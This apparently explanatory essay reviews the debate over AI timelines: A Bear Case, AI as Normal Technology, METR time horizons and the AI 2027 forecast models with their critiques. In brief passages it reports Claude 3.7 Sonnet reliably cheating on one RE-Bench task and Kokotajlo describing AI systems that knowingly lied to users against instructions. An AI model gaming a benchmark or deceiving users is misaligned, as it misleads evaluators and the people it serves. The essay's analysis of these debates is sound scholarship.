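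Ruthenis answered that new technologies often come from outside the leading line of work; the car, for example, did not come from breeding better horses. The example supports his expectation of a new design but leaves the timing open, because the first cars were only a little better than horses. He agreed that the speed of takeoff was a separate question and declined to pursue it there. The one-year figure, which makes the forecast frightening, is therefore the least supported part of *A Bear Case*.

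### The exchange with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo asked about software engineering, which he thought language models would probably "solve" within a few years. He meant that an AI company could replace the teams of engineers working under a scientist with teams of AIs. Ruthenis expected the models to automate parts of the work, such as simple apps, but to lose track of larger projects.

Kokotajlo then suggested that he and Ruthenis had found a double crux, a single point on which both of their larger conclusions depended. Both thought AI systems mainly needed to get better at general-purpose long-horizon agency. Kokotajlo thought models had probably been improving at it for several years and that practice on varied tasks would teach skills that carry over to new ones. Ruthenis thought models had made little progress and would probably make little more in the next few years.

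Ruthenis did expect some carry-over, but only on tasks up to a fixed length. He had once expected reasoning models to learn a compact method of reasoning that would work for as long as a problem required. Instead, he saw each new model reason somewhat longer than the last, at a much greater cost. This disagreement is hard to test because agents' time horizons could rise for years under either view. If each doubling took ten times as much compute and companies tripled their compute every year, horizons would still double about every two years for as long as companies could afford it. The two views can be told apart by how much each doubling costs and whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

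They also disagreed about whether training could produce good judgment where no program can score it. Kokotajlo argued that very long tasks would teach it indirectly, because a model that learns to prove theorems requiring months of effort must also learn which intermediate results are worth proving. Ruthenis replied that reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything. If a proof requires 100 correct choices in a row and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

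The proposed solution was to train on short problems first. Kokotajlo guessed that companies would double both the number of training problems and their average length every six months. In the example above, the model solves 10-step problems 35% of the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. If training on these problems raised its accuracy to 99% per choice, it would solve 100-step problems 37% of the time.

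Ruthenis predicted that this would fail, for a reason not included in the arithmetic. He believed that a model handles a problem by overlapping patterns it has learned, whereas a person who works on something for long enough builds a new and simpler picture of it. More practice would improve the patterns, but training can't reward the other way of thinking if the model never tries it. Another commenter offered some evidence against this view. A model with only 70 million weights had done surprisingly well on a standard set of mathematics problems when allowed 10,000 attempts at each. Useful reasoning may therefore be less rare than it looks, although the problems were short and some correct answers in so many attempts will be lucky guesses.

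A third participant, also sceptical of language models, distinguished long tasks by how easily one worker could hand them to another. If Bob could take over from Alice after a short talk and a look at her notes, a future model could probably do the job too. Tasks are harder for a model when Alice has spent months learning how one company's software or staff fit together and most of what she learned isn't written down. Ruthenis doubted that many real tasks were easy to hand over. But if much of AI research is, he could be right about general agency while *AI 2027* is right that language models will greatly accelerate research.

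When other commenters asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he gave a list:

- models that supply useful hypotheses for his own research on the theory of agents;
- competent people starting to follow models' advice on business or research, instead of directing them;
- a model that plays games like Pokémon well without any training on them;
- a good score on a benchmark made from the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics;
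- agents that build a very large program for a new problem without human help;
- reasoning skills that spread, in ways he found alarming, to areas where progress is hard to measure.

One reader complained that a system able to do these things would already be close to AGI, so the list gave no early warning. Ruthenis accepted the complaint. He had mainly wanted to show that his view could be wrong, and he suspected that some smaller observation he had not thought of yet would be the one to persuade him. Kokotajlo's position can be tested too. If companies train agents on a much wider range of tasks, and on much longer ones, and the agents still fail at long tasks that are unfamiliar, then practice does not carry over as he expected. He qualified his view with "probably", not "definitely", and put his 50% mark in 2028, with perhaps 30% of his probability spread over the 2030s.

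A later comment bears directly on the first item in the list. A researcher who had found language models useless for mathematical work from 2022 to 2024 reported that Claude 3.7 could answer questions about a large pile of notes. Claude 4 could turn a rough idea into definitions and sometimes find the next step of a proof, though the proofs still went wrong soon afterwards. Ruthenis replied that the researcher had usually done 90% of the work by the time the model contributed a good idea, and asked to hear how later models did. The comment describes only one person's experience, but Ruthenis's list would not have captured this kind of gradual change.

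### AI as Normal Technology: from invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on the delay between a new ability and its effects on people, so their argument does not require language models to stall. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide that delay into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The first is invention, the second is innovation, and the last two together make up diffusion.

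| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last steps to a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

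A good benchmark score belongs to the first row and may reveal little about the others. An AI system that passes the bar exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, which lawyers don't do in their daily work. Narayanan and Kapoor call one part of the problem the gap between capability and reliability, meaning that a system may be able to do a task and still not do it correctly every time.

This gap can take away most of the benefit of an impressive system. A law office might have 100 contracts that each take an hour to review by hand, and an AI that reviews them instantly and gets 90 right. The office doesn't know which ten are wrong, so a lawyer has to check all of them. If each check takes ten minutes, checking them all and redoing the ten wrong reviews takes about 27 hours, and the office saves nearly three quarters of its time. If each check takes 50 minutes, the total is 93 hours,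 and raising the AI's accuracy to 99% would only reduce it to 84 hours. The large saving comes when the office trusts the system enough to stop checking, which may happen long after the system becomes capable.

A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor had also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that in early 2026 they and other researchers proposed that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability had lagged behind.

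Even a reliable product takes time to spread. One study found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market products, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But most people used it rarely. Its use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. A computer cost far more to try than a chatbot, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much either had changed people's work.

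The largest gains usually require organisations to change as well. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories, which brought its full benefit only after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Radiology shows the risk of predicting a profession's future directly from a model's abilities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists are still better than AI at some particular skill, and jobs may involve more than their component tasks.

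### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder in which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Programmable computers removed the need to build a new machine for every task. Machine learning let developers supply examples instead of writing out rules, and language models let users describe what they want in a sentence. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that covers legal scholarship, found the ladder helpful for understanding why progress takes time, since much of the work is slow and social and companies cannot skip it by buying more chips.

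If every rung reduces the effort, the effort might disappear on the top one, where a general AI would do everything at once. That has nearly happened in some areas. Language models make it almost trivial to build a translation app, and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to beat everyone at chess in a few hours, with little more than the rules and a lot of computing power.

Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero could lose a million games without harming anyone, but a car company could only expand its tests as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences and a computer cannot easily simulate the task. They expect even stricter limits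 where knowledge comes from experiments on people, such as drug trials or new economic policies.

AI research itself seems closer to chess than to driving, since much of it consists of code and experiments on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that AI's benefits and harms come from its use in the world, so faster inventions would still have to go through the later stages. They also answered that more research does not always produce more new ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and an analysis of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI systems that wrote thousands of papers might make that worse. This second answer seems weaker against *AI 2027*, because a company that directs its own AI researchers doesn't depend on citations.

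### Why they call superintelligence incoherent

People who write about superintelligence often place mice, chimpanzees and humans on a line of increasing intelligence, with future AI much further along. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture because intelligence has no agreed definition across species and does not fit on a single scale. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people owe most of their power to tools rather than their brains. Since AI is one of those tools, better AI also makes people more capable.

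They accept that machines can far exceed people at particular tasks, such as chess, which depends on massive calculation. But they think that in many tasks the world itself limits how well anyone can do. They chose two test cases, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, particularly when those people worked in teams with simple software.

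A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a good human team gives the favourite a 60% chance in each of a group of elections, and the favourites do win 60% of the time. The team's average score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If the rest is pure chance, nobody can improve on that. But if an analyst with the same information could sort the elections into two equal groups, one where the favourite wins 90% of the time and one where it wins 30%, forecasting those probabilities would give an average score of 0.15. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim implies that the best human teams have already found nearly all such distinctions.

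In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit on forecasting should happen to lie at the human level, and pointed out that the apparent ceiling has kept rising. In 1980, professional pundits seemed to be the best forecasters available. Philip Tetlock's research then identified ordinary people who did better, and later teams with better software beat the best individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never meant a permanent ceiling. They said better polls and tools would improve forecasts, and people would use those tools too. This answers the historical point but makes the prediction harder to test, because AI must now be compared with teams of people who have AI.

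AI Futures Project answered the wider charge that superintelligence is an incoherent concept by comparing intelligence with size. It is unclear whether a long thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. A word can be vague in close cases and still be useful in extreme ones. This is a good reply to the charge, but it does not show that anyone can build a superintelligence, or that intelligence gives as much power as *AI 2027* assumes.

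### Replies on speed and on the word "normal"

AI Futures Project's main objection to the slow-diffusion argument was that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can open a chatbot without the budget, contract and staff training that a hospital's sepsis tool needs. The group cited surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to write code, and the share of legal professionals who used AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

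Figures like these show how many people have tried AI, but much less about how far they depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. Both sides have a case, because they are measuring different stages of adoption. Individuals have taken up AI very quickly, while hospitals and law firms have barely begun to reorganise around it.

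The more serious objection is that the *AI 2027* scenario depends on only a few adopters, namely the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies faced little regulation, knew their own products better than anyone, and already used their latest models internally. If the decisive events happen inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could remove some of them, for example by helping officials cut regulations, so the disagreement about speed becomes one about how much power AI would have.

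The group argued that learning to drive need not take AI two decades, since a teenager does it in a few months from far fewer examples. If future AI needs less data, the cycle of testing and improvement will be shorter. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it depends on an improvement in learning that language models had not yet made. Even an AI that learned quickly would have to wait for new drugs and economic policies to show their effects.

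They also disagree about what a forecaster may do without a track record to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that probabilities of AI catastrophe mean little, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. AI Futures Project answered that this is true of many risks that governments take seriously. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, a quarter of the estimates for nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. In early March 2020, people who waited for proof that the new coronavirus would spread everywhere acted later than those who extrapolated from the growth in cases. The pandemic is a single case chosen in hindsight, but it shows that a risk can be too uncertain to estimate without being unlikely.

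Other critics objected to the word "normal". The magazine Prospect called Narayanan and Kapoor's paper important and set it beside an interview in which Kokotajlo described AI systems that seemed to lie to their users knowingly, against their instructions. If Kokotajlo's description is right, AI could spread as slowly as electricity did and still pose problems that no earlier technology has.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by the Substack writer oliviahelens, makes this objection on logical grounds. In her reading, Narayanan and Kapoor infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that "this is continuous with past technologies", and from that that "AI is normal". She accepts the first statement, at least for the early years, and says they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she argues that a gradual change can still be unprecedented.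 She cares about whether AI might alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and she thinks it might.

The objection succeeds against the argument as she presents it, because gradual change does not prove continuity with the past. But Narayanan and Kapoor may not rely on that argument. They write in their guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they expect AI to affect the world as much as electricity did. Their central claim is that harm and benefit come from deployment, which leaves people many chances to intervene. To refute that claim, a critic has to describe how those chances would disappear, as *AI 2027* tries to do.

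### What each side expected by 2027 and after

When members of AI Futures Project kept asking what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would look pretty much like 2025. They declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, saying that people's choices could lead to very different futures. AI Futures Project guessed from the pair's comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they expected 50 to 100 years to pass before anything stranger happened, but neither had given such a figure.

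Narayanan and Kapoor also told readers not to agree with them merely because GPT-5 had been a disappointment. Their forecast of slow effects allowed for continued rapid progress in capabilities, so a single weak release or breakthrough would not be evidence for or against it. That position is consistent, but it means that news about models can hardly test the theory. Evidence about use could test it, such as how many hours people work with AI, how much they delegate without checking, and whether productivity jumps. Narayanan and Kapoor were planning to turn their agent leaderboard into an early warning system for abilities that could have large real-world effects, and said that such abilities would challenge their theory much more strongly. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong.

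Taylor Lunt published a list of predictions for the end of 2027. Lunt's doubts rested on how little computation a transformer can do at each step. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, instead offered five scenarios, ranging from an AI winter, in which interest and funding collapse, to an intelligence explosion. A range that wide is useful for testing plans, but almost any outcome would fall inside it.

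In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote an essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, and both thought it might still regularly fail at mundane human tasks. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that what they called strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but would no longer be one if companies built and deployed strong AGI in the near future.

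The last two statements show that the teams disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly over whether strong AGI is coming soon. The first two make that disagreement hard to settle early, because a year in which models get nearly perfect test scores but still fail at simple errands would fit both teams' predictions.

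## April to December 2025: the models behind the AI 2027 dates and their critics

The *AI 2027* team released two supplements alongside the story to support its dates. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, and in the other supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the later steps to superintelligence would take. Both supplements use simulations, and anyone can download the code and try other numbers. The timelines forecast relies heavily on a measurement METR had published a month earlier.

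### How METR measured time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave people and AI agents the same 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. The researchers defined a task's length as the average time taken by the people who completed it, and made their own estimates for the 21 tasks without timed attempts.

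Each agent then tried each task about eight times. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln h − ln t)</sup>)

Here t is the time the task takes humans, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 would succeed at 91% of four-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The researchers found a similar gap in real models, whose 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

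In the first version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, at about 50 minutes. The horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, was two seconds. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) around mid-2029.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary for general readers, pointed out that such dates are not very sensitive to errors in the measured task lengths. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, agents would need about 3.3 extra doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 10) to reach a given level, a delay of roughly two years. The growth rate matters more, and estimating it from only 2024 and 2025 models brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years, although few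 models came out in that period.

METR's researchers also examined how far their results might apply to real work. They scored the longer tasks for messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar rate. They then tested agents on a few repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these repairs as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon may therefore mean work that takes a newcomer an hour but takes someone who knows the code only 3 to 12 minutes.

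The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fast growth within that range would be a poor guide to growth beyond it, and the *AI 2027* forecast started within it, at 15 minutes.

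### Extending the time horizon trend

In their simpler method, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated what time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks and when the trend would reach it. They used the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month trend and the faster recent ones.

They disagreed widely about how long a horizon would be enough. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would do. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. These figures are in working time, so a year means 2,000 hours.

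They also assigned probabilities to different shapes of growth. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months; 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before; and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

In the superexponential case, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The total time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

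T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

As n grows, 0.9<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches but never exceeds 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. With a plain exponential, n doublings take 4.5 × n months, which has no upper limit.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Plain exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
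|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times Jurkovic's. Using the higher target delays the forecast by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by less than eight months if it is superexponential. Anyone who accepts the superexponential curve will expect a superhuman coder before the end of the decade, almost regardless of how capable they think it must be.

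The forecasters also added about four months to these figures for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. They then shortened the whole period, assuming that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. They applied this last adjustment to every curve, so even their "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially.

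Their main argument for the superexponential was that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones. A person who can run a one-month project probably needs few new skills to run a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. They also cited the faster growth since 2024, but acknowledged that the evidence for it was only a few data points.

### Benchmarks and gaps

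Lifland put more weight on a different method, which estimates when models will saturate RE-Bench and then adds the time needed to get from there to real work. It leaves out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks, one because models could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts, and used an S-shaped curve to project that models would reach that score in 2026.

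An AI at that level would still be unable to do much of what an engineer at an AI company does, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024.

| What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
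| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's forecasters expected the shortest wait for month-long projects but a much longer one for work without ready-made tests. They noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times. An agent that improves by trying many things and checking the score may do badly when there is no score to check. Ruthenis had raised a similar doubt about training on checkable problems.

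The simulation drew a value for each gap from a wide distribution, added the values and shortened the total to allow for help from AI. The table below gives each forecaster's median date, as of April 2025, for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon trend | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | |
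| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall judgments, which also allow for factors such as politics and the economy, are all later than the models' medians. The ranges given by Lifland and FutureSearch extend past 2050.

### titotal's critique and the reply

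In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast after going through its code. titotal objected mainly to the superexponential curve, which reaches infinity on the same date whatever horizon it starts from. A Reddit user had shown how strange this was by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and its median was 2035. By the formula above, the change adds nearly 36 doublings to those needed to reach Lifland's ten-year target but delays reaching it by only eight months, from 37 months to 45.

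Lifland answered that nobody should keep the same superexponential curve after such a change, because the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it also weakens the original forecast, which often applied superexponential growth from a 15-minute horizon onwards.

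titotal also showed how little the data could settle. Two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The forecast had also fixed the 10% reduction as a single number, without any range of uncertainty, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

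The other findings concerned the way the forecast worked and how the team had presented it:

- The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench never entered the simulation. The forecasters had entered their own ranges, such as September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland.
- If extended backwards, the simulation implied that AI had already made progress about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate for AI's effect on algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%.
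- A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, whereas the simulation used 10%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed the graph was unrepresentative and apologised for it, withdrew one of their arguments for the superexponential, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They also agreed they should have explained that the "exponential" case speeds up too.

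Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their use of judgment, arguing that too little data exists to forecast such a technology by extrapolation alone. They also defended their assumed ceiling for RE-Bench. titotal had found that if the ceiling was fitted to the data instead of assumed, the curve would level off near the scores AI had already reached. They replied that known solutions scored 1.0, so a much lower ceiling made no sense. They seem right about this, though it doesn't explain why the simulation didn't use the published curve. They also said that ruling out the superexponential would make a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

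The team later described a mistake in a line of code that controlled how quickly AI's help with research grows. Suppose the progress multiplier is 1.1 today and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters meant to interpolate the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code interpolated the multipliers themselves and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. This greatly overstated how much AI speeds up research in the middle of the forecast and brought the median forward by about nine months.

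AI Futures Project's fuller reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came out later in 2025. It reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median under the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. This 27-month change came without any new evidence about AI, which shows how much the original date depended on choices in the model.

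Readers also argued about what such a model is for. One commenter said that forecasters who choose both the curve and its parameters by feel might as well draw the graph by hand. Another saw the calculation as a way to check that the team's broader view did not contradict known trends. Lifland replied that the modelling had also changed the team's minds, and that it was a large part of why Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028. Even so, the model's output reflected the team's judgment more than it did measurement.

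### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing then. In the forecast's three steps, the AI becomes a superhuman researcher, then a superintelligent researcher (vastly better than the best human at AI research), and finally a superintelligence (vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task). For each step, the forecasters estimated how many years human researchers would need on their own, then divided by the progress multiplier.

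The multiplier rises during each step, so the division takes a little calculus. If a step needs H human-only years and the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the work gets done, the calendar time is:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Calendar years in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
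| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula closely reproduces the last two results. For the top row, it gives 0.40 years because it leaves out a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher and needs no extra time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the calendar time to 0.34 years, or about four months, so the published figure follows from the inputs.

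The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. The forecasters assumed that it takes ten years of human research to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the best one. Those five years increase total research effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next jump as twice as large, so total effort must grow by half twice, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes nearly 19 more years. If the earlier jump took ten years instead of five, it would double total effort from 10 years to 20. The next jump would then require two more doublings, from 20 years to 80, which would take 60 years of research. The calendar time would rise from under four months to about eleven.

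Small changes in the guesses therefore make a large difference to the results, and the published ranges are wide. The 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year figure and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year figure.

### Are the inputs guesses?

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt argued that the takeoff forecast was guesswork presented as mathematics. Lunt traced the step from coder to researcher back to four cases, each with a probability and a length of time: the coder is already a researcher (15%, no extra time), it needs new training that takes no more compute (25%, two years), it needs training that takes more compute (30%, five years), or it needs a scientific advance (30%, five years). Lunt suspected that the percentages were close to 25% only because there were four options, and saw no reason why an advance should take five years instead of a month or a thousand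 years.

Lunt described the calculation as three or four human years with a fivefold speed-up, which would give 0.6 to 0.8 years. The published figure of 0.3 years depends on the speed-up rising to 25-fold along the way. But the main criticism is largely correct. The forecasters' only historical evidence for the five years was that AI had overcome similar obstacles in game-playing within about a decade. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to both supplements that the forecasts relied "substantially on intuitive judgment".

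The multipliers also have a weak basis. To get the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways that cheap, fast coding could help research. For example, a company could give all its chips to its best project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and waste less compute on bugs (another 1.2 to 2 times). These and two smaller factors gave a speed-up of 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

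The same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and used 25 instead, because two estimates based partly on surveys were 26 and 24. The surveys were small and informal. In one, eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave a median estimate that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Rejecting 417 was sensible, but it also casts doubt on the 5, which came from the same method.

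Even so, a guess can be better than nothing if readers can see how the forecast depends on it. Someone who thinks the step from coder to researcher would take humans 40 years can put that into the formula and get four calendar years. Someone who accepts the four human years but expects multipliers of only 2 and 5 gets 1.3 years. Lunt also relied on intuition, as Lunt said openly, and didn't show how the predictions depended on it. The takeoff forecast shows what follows from a set of beliefs but gives little independent reason to hold them.

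### Amdahl's law and bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if a share s of the work in a process stays at its old speed, the whole process can never go more than 1/s times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applied this rule to AI research. Suppose research consists of 200 activities and AI gives no useful help with ten of them, which together make up 1% of the work. Research can then speed up at most 100 times, however quickly AI does everything else. For the multiplier to reach 25, the work that AI can't speed up must be less than 4% of the total, and for it to reach 2,000, less than 0.05%.

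Kokotajlo and Lifland had already responded to a version of this objection, arguing that AI can also improve the choice of experiments. If researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI can't speed that up, progress can still more than double if the AI picks experiments that are more than twice as informative. The essay answered that research has many different parts, and better choices in one won't make up for every delay elsewhere. It added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

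A commenter on the essay pointed out that the objection depends on how the milestones are defined. A superhuman researcher must match the best humans at the whole job while working 30 times faster. If the awkward 1% also goes 30 times faster, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. The essay's writer accepted this narrow point. The remaining dispute is over how long it takes to build such a system, because an AI that is still poor at some essential part of research has not reached the milestone. A longer wait means a larger H in the formula, and the writer's doubts about AI's uneven abilities are a good reason to expect one.

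The objection is stronger for the superhuman coder, because people still choose the experiments at that stage. It also applies to computing power at every stage. The takeoff forecast made some allowance for this, since a researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. The forecasters estimated that this would cut the gain from 30 times to about 7. They based the reduction on two informal polls about working with more or less compute, one with six respondents. The same commenter, who had defended the forecast against Amdahl's law, still thought its multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long.

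### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both supplements with a single simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In its three stages, AI automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

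The model still extends METR's trend, but it measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A training run with ten times the compute, and algorithms that need a third as much compute for the same result, has 30 times the effective compute. If shortages of chips, power or money slow the growth of compute, time horizons in the model grow more slowly too.

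Software improves through research effort, which is the number of experiments a company can run with its coding labour and compute, multiplied by its research taste. Ideas also get harder to find. The model represents this with the equation:

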